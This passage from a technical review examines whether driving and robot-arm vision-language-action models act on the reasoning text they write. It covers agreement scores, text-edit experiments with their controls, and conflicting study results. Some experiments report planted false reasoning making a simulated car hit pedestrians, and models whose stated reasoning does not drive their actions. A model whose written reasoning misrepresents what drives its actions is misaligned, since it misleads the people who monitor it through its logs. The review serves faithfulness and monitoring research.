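Bends in the road could explain the near-50% score in the Alpamayo result, but the median gap is harder to explain. If roads curve left and right regardless of which way the car is nudging, and the curves are larger than the nudges, a model that always did what it wrote would still score near 50%. Random bends scatter the end points of both the left-nudge and right-nudge groups but should not pull the groups together. If the car always nudged 1.5 metres in the stated direction, the median gap should therefore be roughly 3 metres. With about 150 scenes, that estimate could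 easily be off by a metre or two, but the observed gap of one centimetre is still surprisingly small.

The use of the end point is a second weakness, and it may account for the rest. A car that nudges around a bin usually returns to the middle of its lane, and if it does so within 6.4 seconds, its end point doesn't show the nudge. Manalu and colleagues describe no correction for either problem. The largest shift from the lane centre would be a better measure, and until someone recounts the scenes using it, the Alpamayo figures are weak evidence of contradiction.

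The human labels are a poor replacement because they cover a much easier sample. By those labels, 74 of 100 paths from Alpamayo-1.5 did what the text stated. But Yu and colleagues had first discarded 50 of 150 texts as ungrounded, unsafe or incoherent, including 26 of the 42 that proposed a lane change, and many of the texts they kept state only that the car will stay in its lane.

These objections don't undermine AutoVLA's high score, since a gap of 7 metres suggests turns and lane changes that could not be mistaken for a gentle bend. The score is still limited because AutoVLA receives a driving instruction as input, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and the left turn.

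### A 48% figure for Alpamayo-R1

*Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026), a workshop paper, reports a mean consistency of only 48.3% between Alpamayo-R1's text and its paths. The 300 outputs tested come from 100 driving clips with three random seeds each, so the effective sample is closer to 100.

Keyword matching identified the stated action, and fixed thresholds determined whether the car had carried it out. A "stop" had to end with the car below 0.5 m/s, and a "turn" had to move it more than a metre to the stated side. By these rules, the car carried out 62.1% of the stops it announced, 69.0% of the decelerations, and 100% of the nudges and lane-keeping actions.

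These figures do not fit together well. The paper reports 78 mismatches. Even if each were in a different output, 222 of the 300 outputs would have none, which is 74%, not 48%. The average may include outputs in which the keyword search found no action to check, but the paper does not explain the difference. The perfect score for nudges is also hard to reconcile with the chance-level result that Manalu and colleagues found for the same model. Mayumu and colleagues give rules for stopping, slowing and turning but none for nudging or lane keeping, so those two categories may have passed by default.

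The stopping rule is probably too harsh. A car that brakes gently from 15 m/s, losing 2 m/s every second, is still moving at 2.2 m/s when its 6.4-second path ends. The rule counts this as a failure even though the car is stopping as announced. Mayumu and colleagues suggest instead that the path decoder handles sideways movement naturally but has no explicit way to commit to a speed. That seems unlikely, because the decoder outputs accelerations and curvatures.

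A deeper problem is that their formal definition of faithfulness requires the text to add almost no information about the path once the scene is known. Suppose a model sees the same street ten times, writes "stop" five times and "proceed" five times, and always does what it has written. Its text plainly drives its path. But the text also adds a lot of information about the path that the scene doesn't provide, so the definition would classify this model as unfaithful, while a model that ignored its text entirely would pass.

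The safest finding in the paper is that Alpamayo-R1 sometimes outputs text saying the vehicle will stop alongside a plan that keeps it moving. How often this happens is unclear.

### Asking an agent what it knows, then what it would do

"System One" models choose an agent's next action by scoring a list of options in a single pass. This is fast, but it leaves no text to compare with the choice. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) get a model's picture of the situation by questioning it. They show the model the agent's goal, history and permitted actions, and ask what the agent should do next. Separately, they ask factual questions about the same moment, such as whether the last action succeeded or what the agent is carrying. They don't include the model's answer to one question when they ask another.

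They did this for 19,663 situations from text games, customer-service tasks, web navigation and coding. The table shows the results for JEV (a commercial System One model), Google's Gemma-4-31B (run without reasoning) and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 (which reasons before it answers).

| | JEV | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facts right, action right | 66.0% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| All facts right, action wrong | 17.3% | 15.3% | 9.9% |
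| Some fact wrong, action right | 10.4% | 7.6% | 4.0% |
| Some fact wrong, action wrong | 6.4% | 3.6% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues emphasise that most wrong actions follow correct reading (73% for JEV and 85% for GPT-6.1). JEV's share is lower than it would be if reading had no bearing on acting. JEV answers every factual question correctly in 83% of situations, so about 83% of its errors would then follow correct reading. It chooses correctly 79% of the time when it has all the facts right and 62% of the time when it does not. Reading and acting are therefore linked, though far from perfectly, and part of the link may only reflect that some situations are hard both to read and to act on.

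Some choices counted as errors were not mistakes. The researchers checked the choices marked wrong in three simulated games by computing the shortest remaining solution. Of those GPT-6.1 made after a correct reading, 34% were equally good moves in one game, 64% in another and 96% in the third.

A wrong action after correct answers is puzzling only if those answers determine the right action, so the team built 1,200 situations in which they did. Each contained a history with the relevant facts scattered through it and an ordered list of four rules, with the instruction to apply the first one whose condition held. JEV answered the factual questions almost perfectly. It chose the right action every time when given the facts without the history, but 79% of the time when given the history.

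Adding JEV's own earlier answers to the history raised its accuracy to 97%, while adding correct but irrelevant facts lowered it to 75%. So JEV could extract the facts and apply the rules separately, but often failed to do both at once. This makes questioning an agent an unreliable way to learn what it is acting on, because the agent may describe its situation correctly when asked yet choose its action without making full use of the same information.

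The remedy worked much less well in ordinary situations, where JEV's own answers added 2.1 percentage points and listing the questions without answers added 1.8. In a household text game, providing correct facts chosen for their relevance to the decision improved accuracy by 5.3 points, while correctly stating the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or going to an appliance, improved it by 16.3. Such a sub-goal is already close to an action, as is "nudge left" in a driving text.

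### Writing the right answer and choosing another

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), the model writes its reasoning and its choice in one piece of text, so it can read its own conclusion when it acts. The task is a bandit problem, in which an agent faces several buttons with unknown average rewards and tries to collect as much as it can in 50 presses. A standard algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), scores each button by combining its average reward so far with a bonus that is larger for buttons pressed less often, then presses the button with the highest score.

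The researchers prompted Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out this algorithm, compute the values and act on them. In 87% of cases, the button with the highest value in the model's working was the correct one. But after correct working, the model chose that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made the "greedy" choice, the best of the buttons it had already tried. The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%. The two choices can differ only when the best button is one the model has never pressed, so in these failures Gemma2 calculated that it should try a new button and then pressed a familiar one.

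Gemma2 is old and small by current standards, so the size of the gap may not generalize to today's agents. But the experiment shows that a model's correct conclusion need not determine its action, even when the model writes that conclusion just before acting.

### Why a match counts for less than a mismatch

If the labels are right, a conflict between text and action means that either the text did not control the action or the agent translated it badly into action. Either way, a person who relied on the text would have expected a different action, so a monitor can raise an alarm without determining which happened.

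A match is much less informative. Even high consistency is not enough to show faithfulness, because a red light can cause an agent to write "slow down" and, separately, to brake. Nguyen and colleagues believe this happens in ORION. When they replaced each model's text, Alpamayo-1.5's path followed the meaning of the new words, but ORION's did not. If they are right, ORION's text matters less than Alpamayo-1.5's, even though ORION has the better overall agreement score.

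A low score can also hide real influence. If a text makes the car plan to go 5% slower than it otherwise would, rules with a 10% threshold may still record a mismatch.

Testers could learn more from the same logs by running the model several times on identical images and pairing each path with the text from a different run. If the swapped texts match the paths as well as the originals do, the scene explains the agreement. If the originals match better, the text probably had some effect, since the images were the same in every run. Mayumu and colleagues could have tried this, because Alpamayo-R1's explanation changed with the random seed in 88 of their 100 clips. Many of those changes may only be rewording, however, and if the model reaches the same decision in every run, swapping texts can't show whether the text matters. The tester then has to write an alternative text and insert it.

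## Rewriting a driving model's reasoning while the scene stays the same

A *text edit* replaces the stated picture while everything else the agent receives stays the same, and the agent then acts on the replacement.

The method comes from research on language models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied whether a 175-billion-parameter model used the reasoning it wrote before answering multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with rows of dots. In one problem, the model had to calculate 24% of 30%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. The model depended on its reasoning more for some tasks than for others. Removing the reasoning changed its answer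 on more than 60% of algebra problems, but on fewer than 10% of questions in three sets of science problems.

The same kind of test can detect much weaker effects on a driving path, which can shift by any distance, than on a multiple-choice answer, which can only change or stay the same.

### How the edit works

Suppose a model has written "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" and planned a path that stops. The test then has six steps:

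1. Record the model's text and its planned path.
2. Write a replacement, such as "The path ahead is clear, so there is no need to stop".
3. Give the model the same images, motion history and instruction again, with the replacement where its own text stood.
4. Run the replacement through the network as if the model had just written it.
5. Compute a new path from the same random seed.
6. Measure how far the new path lies from the old one.

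The fourth step takes some care in Alpamayo because its action expert reads the backbone's stored keys and values, which have to match the new words. Nguyen and colleagues rebuild these keys and values by feeding the inserted words through the backbone one at a time. ORION is simpler to edit, since they can replace its answers in the three rounds of questions and then let the planning round run normally.

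The usual measure is *displacement*, the distance between the two paths. If p₁ to pₙ are the points of the old path and q₁ to qₙ the matching points of the new one, then:

```
average displacement    = (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|) / n
end-point displacement  = |pₙ − qₙ|
```

Displacement has no direction, so a car that brakes when its new text calls for braking gets the same score as one that speeds up by the same amount. Manalu and colleagues use displacement, so their figures measure how strongly a model reacts but not whether it does what the text calls for. Nguyen and colleagues' main measure is the change in how far forward the car plans to travel, which can be positive or negative.

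### Controls

The reinsertion control, in which the tester puts the model's own text back, rules out a fault in the editing procedure. When Nguyen and colleagues did this with the two Alpamayo models, the paths were exactly the same in all 22 runs. ORION's paths moved by less than two millimetres at three seconds, which the researchers attributed to rounding in the graphics processor.

A change in wording alone may also shift the path. To control for this, Manalu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each text, then subtracted the displacement caused by the paraphrase from that caused by the edit. Without this control, a tester could mistake sensitivity to wording for understanding of the content.

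Subtracting distances can understate the effect of meaning, though. Suppose rewording alone shifts a point on the path 0.3 metres sideways, and the new meaning shifts it 0.4 metres forward. The point moves 0.5 metres in total, and subtracting the 0.3 metres due to rewording leaves 0.2 metres, half the true effect of the meaning. A small result after subtraction is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that meaning doesn't affect the path.

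Deleting the text shows whether the model needs any text there. If deletion moves the path as much as a change of meaning does, the tester shouldn't attribute the effect to the text's meaning. But deletion also shortens the input and leaves a gap the model may never have seen in training. Replacing the text with an equally long run of meaningless filler tokens avoids the change in length. It also tests whether the model merely benefits from the extra computation that more tokens allow. Lanham and colleagues found that filler dots did not improve their model's accuracy, so extra computation alone could not explain why reasoning helped it.

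Shuffling the words keeps the length and vocabulary of the text but destroys the sentences. If shuffled text has the same effect as the original, the model was not using the grammar. It could still be responding to single words such as "stop" and "pedestrian", which survive the shuffle. A tester therefore also needs replacement texts that call for different actions.

Each control rules out one possible failure, and Lanham and colleagues claimed no more than that. They had no independent record of how their model actually reached its answers, so they could not know whether their list of possible failures was complete.

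### Missing text and changed meaning

Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning of four driving models in five ways. Two of the edits remove the content, either by deleting it or by replacing it with filler. The other three change the decision by having a language model rewrite it, negating it with a fixed template, or replacing it with a decision sentence from another scene. They ran AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset, and AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models on 349 driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset, mostly with three random seeds.

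The table gives the average displacement in metres, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase. The last column gives the displacement when the model receives blank camera images, which the paper uses for comparison.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
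| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted far more to deletion or filler than to changes in the text's meaning. On average, deletion and filler had 15.65% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while the three edits that changed the decision in the text had 3.26%. These averages count AutoVLA twice, once for each dataset, but counting each model once gives similar figures of about 14% and 3%.

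The comparison is still a little unfair to AutoVLA and ORION. The rewrites covered all of Alpamayo's single-sentence text, but only the explanation of the action in AutoVLA and only the justification that follows the recommended action in ORION. ORION's planner could therefore still draw on the original scene description and recommendation. AutoVLA also kept its driving instruction, so an edit from "left" to "right" may have competed with an instruction to turn left. AutoVLA also showed a real response that is not visible in the averages. Its path moved by 8% to 10% of the blanking effect when a language model rewrote the decision.

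Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. All three changes of decision moved its path substantially, by 14.48% to 19.46% of the blanking effect, but deleting its text moved the path only half a centimetre more than paraphrasing it did.

Alpamayo-1.5 probably relies on the images when its text is deleted, which would make them a backup cause of the kind Mueller warned about. A tester who had tried only deletion would have concluded that the model doesn't use its text.

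Alpamayo-R1 falls in between. It reacted strongly to rewritten decisions but weakly to negated ones and ones taken from other scenes. It also reacted eight times as much to deletion as to filler of the same length, so most of its response to deletion probably came from the empty slot rather than the loss of content.

### How strong is 19%?

Blanking the cameras gives Manalu and colleagues a common reference for comparing models whose paths differ in length, but it is an odd one. Without images, a driving model can continue as its motion history suggests, which may be nearly right on a straight road. Blanking the cameras also removes every obstacle, lane line and bend at once, while editing a sentence usually changes one manoeuvre, so the 19.46% figure does not mean that the text supplies about a fifth of the control.

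A better comparison would be the path of a car that fully obeyed the new text. If a car travelling at 10 m/s responded to an inserted "stop" by braking at 2 m/s², it would be 39 metres short of its original end point after 6.4 seconds. If a nudge of 1.5 metres to the left became an equal nudge to the right, the path would shift by up to 3 metres. The rewritten decisions moved Alpamayo-1.5's end point 2.1 metres more, on average, than paraphrases did.

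So the model does not generally follow its reasoning text when the text conflicts with everything else it receives. The average could reflect a slight response in most scenes, or a full response in a few and none in the rest. Supervising the model would be very different in these two cases, and the spread of results across scenes would show which one is true.

### One repeated word slows ORION

Nguyen and colleagues replaced all three of ORION's answers, which avoids leaving its recommendation in place. They ran their tests in the CARLA simulator, on an empty city street with a green light. They took one replacement text from a moment when ORION had braked and inserted it at every step of other drives.

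The table's first column of figures gives the change in the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds, with the car following its original course. The second gives the car's average speed when it drove with the inserted text throughout.

| Inserted text | Change in planned distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| ORION's own text | 0 m | 6.45 m/s |
| Text from a moment of braking | −0.43 m | 5.43 m/s |
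| The same words, shuffled | −0.42 m | 5.41 m/s |
| "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 m | – |
| "depicts", 3 times per answer | +0.23 m | 8.18 m/s |
| "depicts", 150 times per answer | −3.72 m | 3.53 m/s |
| Pedestrian in the lane, stop | +0.19 m | 8.17 m/s |
| Red light, stop | +0.22 m | 8.18 m/s |
| Accelerate | +0.17 m | 6.35 m/s |

On this street, the shuffled words had as much effect as the original text, and the repeated word had nearly twice as much. On a second, suburban route, the shuffled text had about three quarters of the original's effect. Text that called for a stop made the car drive faster. Even the text from the moment of braking recommended keeping speed and staying in the lane, although it mentioned a stationary car 30 metres ahead.

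Nguyen and colleagues then changed parts of that text separately. At many steps, changing the general description of the street made a difference, but changing the answers about important objects and the driving decision did not. They also tried the word "depicts" alone because it appears in that description on every drive along this route.

Length seems to be part of the explanation. The car was generally slower with more repetitions, and the answers calling for a stop were much shorter than the ones ORION usually writes, which may be why it sped up. But a longer text about a car ahead also made ORION plan to go further, so length can't explain everything. Length might also explain why negation affected ORION more than the other changes of decision in Manalu and colleagues' tests, if the template produced sentences longer than the ones it replaced.

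ORION's text can shorten the planned path by nearly four metres, but the effect does not follow from what the words mean. Nguyen and colleagues call the text "epiphenomenal", which is not quite accurate because the word normally means having no effects. For someone reading the log, the result is as bad as if the text had no effect, since a description of a pedestrian would not indicate whether the car was about to slow.

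Most of these texts were written by people rather than by ORION, so the test may understate the text's influence, as handwritten text did in Macar and colleagues' experiments. A stronger test would take the text ORION writes when a pedestrian is actually present and insert it into the empty-street scene. Still, Manalu and colleagues found the same lack of response to meaning with other images and edits, so the wording is unlikely to explain it.

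### A car that isn't there

Alpamayo-1.5 behaved differently on the same street. Nguyen and colleagues inserted "Stop for the stationary car in the lane because it is blocking the lane" into its reasoning, although the road was empty. After 5.9 seconds, the model's car had travelled 20.1 metres less than it did with the model's own reasoning. A similar sentence about a pedestrian reduced the distance by 14.9 metres.

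These large figures come from repeating the edit at every step and letting the car drive on the result. In a single step, the sentence about the car shortened the path by only 0.39 metres at two seconds, which corresponds to steady braking of about 0.2 m/s². Losing 20.1 metres in 5.9 seconds takes steady braking of nearly 1.2 m/s², about six times as much. Once the car slows a little, its motion history shows the slowdown and the next plan starts from a lower speed, so part of the 20-metre loss probably comes from the motion history. A false sentence that appeared for only one step would do far less harm.

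The response was also in the right direction. Text calling for acceleration lengthened the planned path by only 0.08 metres and had no clear effect over a whole drive on this street. Alpamayo-R1 also responded in the right direction each time, but its responses to the two braking sentences were one-sixth and one-eighth as large as the newer model's.

The most convincing case involves text that Alpamayo-1.5 wrote itself. On the suburban route, the model kept describing speed bumps and animals that did not exist, and it got stuck in all four attempts. When the researchers replaced its text with a sentence about a clear road, it finished the route every time. They did not try a neutral sentence, so it is unclear whether removing the false obstacles was enough or whether the new text also had to prompt the car to accelerate.

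In another experiment, the researchers placed an obstacle ahead of the car in the simulation and kept inserting text into the model's reasoning that said the road was clear. When the model wrote its own reasoning, the car stopped every time. With the inserted text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four out of four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. When the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane, the inserted text had no effect.

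Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an obstacle's visibility limits how much the reasoning text can change the model's actions. The results fit that conclusion, but four trials per condition are too few to show where the limit lies, and a stopped car differs from a pedestrian in more than size. The pattern is worrying for safety engineers because the text had the most influence on how the model responded to the obstacles that were hardest to see.

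These models therefore rank in opposite order on agreement and causation. ORION's actions match its text more often overall, but only Alpamayo-1.5's actions respond to what the text means. Manalu and colleagues found a similar reversal, in which AutoVLA scored far higher than Alpamayo-1.5 on left-right agreement, yet changes in the text's meaning affected Alpamayo-1.5's actions more. The left-right score is unreliable for small nudges, but after two such results it would be hard to defend high agreement as evidence that a model's text influences its actions.

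### Command or description?

Almost all the inserted sentences contain a command, such as "Stop for the stationary car", and the rewrites in Manalu and colleagues' tests change the decision by design. These experiments therefore show that Alpamayo-1.5's text affects its actions, but they provide much less evidence about whether its stated picture of the situation does.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* includes an edit that changes the conclusion of a robot policy's reasoning but keeps its description of the scene. The policy first writes its full reasoning from the images, then acts on the edited version. This edit did nearly as much damage as inserting a fixed text that ignored the scene, so keeping the correct description did little to offset the wrong conclusion.

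The edit was meant to rule out that the policy simply copies direction words such as "turn right". It doesn't fully rule this out, because it changes such words where they occur, and a policy that copied them would go wrong in the same way. The reverse edit, a false description followed by the original command, is missing for driving models. If "there is a stopped car in our lane, keep speed" slowed Alpamayo-1.5 on an empty road, the description would have its own effect.

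### A null result for the same model

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) reached a very different conclusion about Alpamayo-1.5. They took one real scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light, and inserted five different reasoning texts. One described a pedestrian approaching the crosswalk, another described a red light that required emergency braking, and the other three called for accelerating, turning left or turning right. Alpamayo-1.5 produced five paths that lay on top of one another, though a model that used its text should have produced clearly different ones.

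Chembu and colleagues repeated the test with the images hidden, the motion history hidden, and both hidden, and changing the reasoning text never affected Alpamayo-1.5's paths. The text also had no effect on another driving model, OpenREAD, as long as it had the images, but its paths began to spread out once the images were hidden. They describe the reasoning text in both models as "functionally decorative" with respect to action.

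Several differences between the studies might explain their conflicting results, including the simulator's unfamiliar images. Nguyen and colleagues call their effect sizes upper bounds because NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real roads, and the model may rely more on its text when it has trouble with the simulated images. But Manalu and colleagues still found an effect using real recordings in the format the Alpamayo models were built for.

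The two positive results can be compared only roughly, because the edits differ and Manalu and colleagues subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. If Alpamayo-1.5 kept up the gentle braking that Nguyen and colleagues measured in a single step, its path would shift by an average of 1.3 metres over 6.4 seconds. The largest average shift in Manalu and colleagues' table is 0.64 metres. This suggests that the simulator may have inflated the effect, perhaps by a factor of two, but did not create it.

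Empty roads explain less of the difference between the two studies' results than one might expect, because in both studies text that called for a stop contradicted a clear view of the road. Nothing on Nguyen and colleagues' streets gave the car an independent reason to stop or swerve, and their tests with obstacles show that a visible object can override the text. But Chembu and colleagues' scene was also an open junction with a green light.

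The inputs also differed. Chembu and colleagues used nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, with images half a second apart. In the main part of their benchmark, the prompt asks Alpamayo-1.5 to write out its path as a list of coordinates, which is not how its action expert normally produces one. They do not say whether the experiment with inserted texts used the same prompt. Unfamiliar input could disturb the model, though Nguyen and colleagues' argument implies that unfamiliar images should have made the text more influential.

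The scale of measurement better explains the results of the tests in which the model had visual input. Chembu and colleagues judged by eye whether the plotted paths spread apart. On a plot where a 64-metre path is ten centimetres long, a shift of 0.39 metres is about 0.6 millimetres, roughly the width of the line. Even the 2.1-metre shift in the end point that Manalu and colleagues measured would be only about three millimetres. An effect of the size the other studies report could easily have gone unnoticed, particularly in a single scene.

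None of this explains why the text still had no effect when both the images and the motion history were hidden. The text was then the only difference between the five runs, and neither of the hidden inputs could outweigh it. Either Alpamayo-1.5's action expert never uses the text, which would contradict two other studies, or the inserted text did not reach the expert.

Chembu and colleagues don't describe a reinsertion control, but one would not have caught this problem, because a procedure that fails to insert anything leaves the path unchanged and so passes the control. The tester has to check separately that the edit changed the stored keys and values that the expert reads. OpenREAD's response shows that the procedure worked for that model, but doesn't establish that it worked for Alpamayo-1.5.

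Some indirect evidence also suggests that the reasoning text has at least some effect on the path. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) presents a method for Alpamayo-type planners that computes each step towards a path twice, with and without the reasoning text, and then strengthens or weakens the difference. The method improved driving on real Waymo recordings, which it could not have done if removing the text left the path unchanged. However, this result shows only that the presence of text matters, not whether the planner uses its meaning.

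On balance, the text does influence Alpamayo-1.5, but one edit at one moment has a small effect. Chembu and colleagues' result is a reason not to treat the 20.1 metres as typical. Testing their five texts on a few hundred scenes and measuring displacement in metres would settle most of the disagreement.

### Training models without reasoning text

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained separate models with and without reasoning text, rather than editing one model's text. The training data came from nuPlan, a collection of real drives, and GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning text with access to the human driver's future path. The table gives planning scores out of 100 over three seconds. In the open-loop test the model only predicts a path, and in the closed-loop test the simulated car follows it. "Motion data" covers the car's current state, recent positions and navigation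 goal.

| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion data, reasoning text | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images, motion data | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Motion data only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images, reasoning text | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Reasoning text did not improve scores. A model without images of the road scene scored as well as one with them, because a car mostly continues what it is already doing over three seconds. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product and does not mediate between the scene and the plan.

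Comparing separately trained models cannot show whether a model uses its reasoning text to plan. If a network trained without the text succeeds, it has learned another way to plan, but a network trained with the text might still use the text. Manalu and colleagues make this objection, and add that Song and colleagues do not change the text while keeping the model fixed.

That last point is out of date because the current version of the paper includes such an edit. Song and colleagues replaced the driving decision in the model's text with an incompatible one from another scene and let the model continue. The open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.39, and the closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.17. A model that fully followed the wrong decisions would surely have lost more than that. But driving scores can miss small changes, because a path can shift by half a metre and remain acceptable. The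 result is therefore evidence against the text strongly influencing the driving, but it is consistent with the small displacements that Manalu and colleagues measured in other models.

In a more direct test, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded motion, so that a history of moving left became one of moving right, and changed nothing else. The model's planned manoeuvre switched sides to match the new motion history, but in every output they inspected, its text still gave reasons for the original direction.

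Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which did not help, and they came to see the disconnect as a basic feature of how developers currently fine-tune these models. But a model could earn all of their rewards, which covered position, speed and output format, without connecting its text to its path. NVIDIA's published training procedure for the Alpamayo models rewards that connection, so the failure of Song and colleagues' models is not good evidence about Alpamayo-1.5.

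## Rewriting a robot arm's plan, and leaving the plan out

Camera images usually show a driving model what to do next, so its reasoning text adds little. But an image of a bowl, a stove and a wine bottle on a cluttered table doesn't show a robot arm which of them someone wants it to use. Trinh and colleagues at the University of Melbourne made use of this in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, editing both the instruction an arm received and the text it wrote before moving.

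The experiment used a simulated arm controlled by DeepThinkVLA, a 2.9-billion-parameter model that Yin, Lin and colleagues introduced in *DeepThinkVLA* (2025). The model takes in camera images and an instruction, writes a few sentences about the objects and the next movement, and then computes ten actions at once from the images, instruction and text. After those ten actions, it receives new images and writes new text.

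### Four ways to turn on a stove

A program replaces each object name in a text with another from a fixed list, always using the same replacement for a given name, and leaves all other words alone. For example, "Turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". The program can edit the instruction, the reasoning text, both, or neither, which gives four conditions.

With both left alone, the model reads "turn on the stove", writes that the stove's knob needs turning, and succeeds every time.

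In the next condition, the instruction still names the stove, but the edited text might end "Turn the knob on the cream cheese". Success falls to 60%. The difference from the unedited runs is how much a wrong text lowers success when the instruction is right.

The researchers then edit the instruction and let the model write its text from the edited version. With the wrong object named in both the instruction and the text, the arm turns on the stove in only 3.3% of runs.

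The last condition keeps that wrong instruction but gives the model the text it would have written for the right one. Each time the model is due to write, the researchers first run it on the current images with "turn on the stove", keep its text and discard its actions. They then run it again with the wrong instruction and the saved text. Success rises to 90%, although the starting positions are also unchanged and only the text mentions the stove.

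| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success, "turn on the stove" | Success, all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 100% | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, objects renamed | 60.0% | 76.5% |
| Wrong | Written from the wrong instruction | 3.3% | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Written from the correct instruction | 90.0% | 59.3% |

The bottom row is the kind of crossed condition that Pearl's indirect effect requires, with the instruction as the cause and the text as the mediator. Across all ten tasks, correcting both the instruction and the text raises success by 85.8 percentage points. Correcting the text alone raises it by 47.8 points, or 56% of that total. When the instruction is already correct, corrupting the text lowers success by 20.8 points, or 24% of the same total. The 24% is approximate because renaming objects doesn't produce exactly what the model would write from a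 wrong instruction. Still, the gap between the two shares resembles the one in the pedestrian example, where the text mattered less once another input already favoured the right action.

### A passed test and a failed prediction

Each overall figure comes from 600 runs, with 20 runs for each of three random seeds on each of ten tasks. Before running the last condition, the researchers fixed their main analysis, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test comparing the ten task averages in pairs, to test whether the correct text raised success under a wrong instruction. Success rose in all ten tasks, which would happen by chance about once in 1,024 attempts if the text had no effect. The gains ranged from 10 points for putting a wine bottle on a rack to 86.7 points for the stove task. The researchers had measured the other three conditions before writing the analysis plan, so they report no significance test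 for the 20.8-point drop.

They had also predicted that the correct text would bring the arm to within 5 to 15 points of its normal success rate, but the arm remained 38.0 points short. Their registered hypothesis, that the text rather than the instruction determines which object the arm acts on, failed by the criteria they had set in advance. Without those criteria, as Trinh and colleagues point out, a gain of 47.8 points would have looked like evidence that the text almost entirely determines the choice of object.

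The instruction therefore probably has a substantial effect on the action that doesn't go through the plan. The size of this effect is uncertain, because two contradictory texts may disrupt the model's behavior in a way that neither would alone.

Another problem is that the procedure for inserting text duplicates the markers that open and close the reasoning text, which never happens in an ordinary run. The researchers checked the procedure's effect at only one moment, in a task outside the ten. Reinserting the model's own text there changed parts of the first action by up to 0.024, when the largest movement in that action was 0.092. This control should produce no change, and it produced none for the Alpamayo models.

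Doubled markers contain no information about stoves, so they can't explain why the arm went back to the right object. They could explain part of the 20.8-point drop and the 38.0-point shortfall, since both figures compare runs with inserted text against ordinary runs. Inserting text doesn't always hurt performance, since the arm put the bowl on top of the cabinet in 98.3% of runs with a wrong inserted text, slightly more than in ordinary runs. But Trinh and colleagues did not reinsert the model's own text over whole runs, and until someone does, the 20.8-point drop is the least secure of the three main results.

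Success rates also don't record what the arm did when it failed. The researchers viewed five stove runs in which the instruction was right and the text was wrong. In three, the text named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was on the table, and the arm turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the text named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the arm went for it. If this pattern holds more widely, the model follows its instruction when the text names an object that isn't there. Most names on the replacement list belong to objects missing from the scene, so the average drop in success may understate the effect of false text that names an object the arm can find.

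The swap renames objects in both the description and the command. It shows that the text helps select the object, but not whether a false description would affect the selection if the command after it were correct.

### Scenes that don't give the goal away

The ten tasks come from LIBERO-Goal, one of four suites in a standard set of simulated table-top tasks. In earlier experiments, Trinh and colleagues renamed the objects in the model's text across all four suites but left the instruction correct.

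| Suite | What the scene reveals | Success lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One scene, ten different goals | 19.3 |
| Spatial | The goal is always to put a bowl on a plate; two bowls look identical | 6.2 |
| Long | Nine scenes for ten tasks, so the scene nearly fixes the task | 4.7 |
| Object | The goal is always to put something in a basket; each task has its own scene | 3.2 |

All ten goals in the Goal suite are possible in the same scene, so a model can't tell from the images which one the instruction specifies. In the Long suite, a model could nearly always be right by learning which task belongs to which kitchen, whatever its text said. A model's dependence on its text shows up in tasks where the text contains information that the images lack.

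The rule makes sense, but the evidence for it is thin. It rests on four suites, which also differ in task length and in how many of the replacement names match something on the table. The researchers planned to test the rule task by task, but withdrew the analysis after finding that their measure of how much the scene determines the goal was constant within three of the suites.

It also needs to cover inputs other than images. In the Goal suite, a correct instruction also names the goal, and the text had more than twice as much influence when the instruction was wrong. So even when a scene permits several actions, a tester should check what other inputs could indicate which one to take. For a driving model, a fork with two open roads is a poor test of the text if a navigation instruction already reads "turn left". The tester should also report results separately for each type of scene, because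 averaging the four suites would reduce a 19-point effect to about 8 points.

### The same model, apparently indifferent to its text

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion about DeepThinkVLA. They ran the same 100 episodes with different texts replacing the model's own, and kept the instruction correct throughout.

| Text supplied | Success |
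|---|---|
| The model's own | 86% |
| Corrected to match the scene | 89% |
| False about what the gripper holds | 87% |
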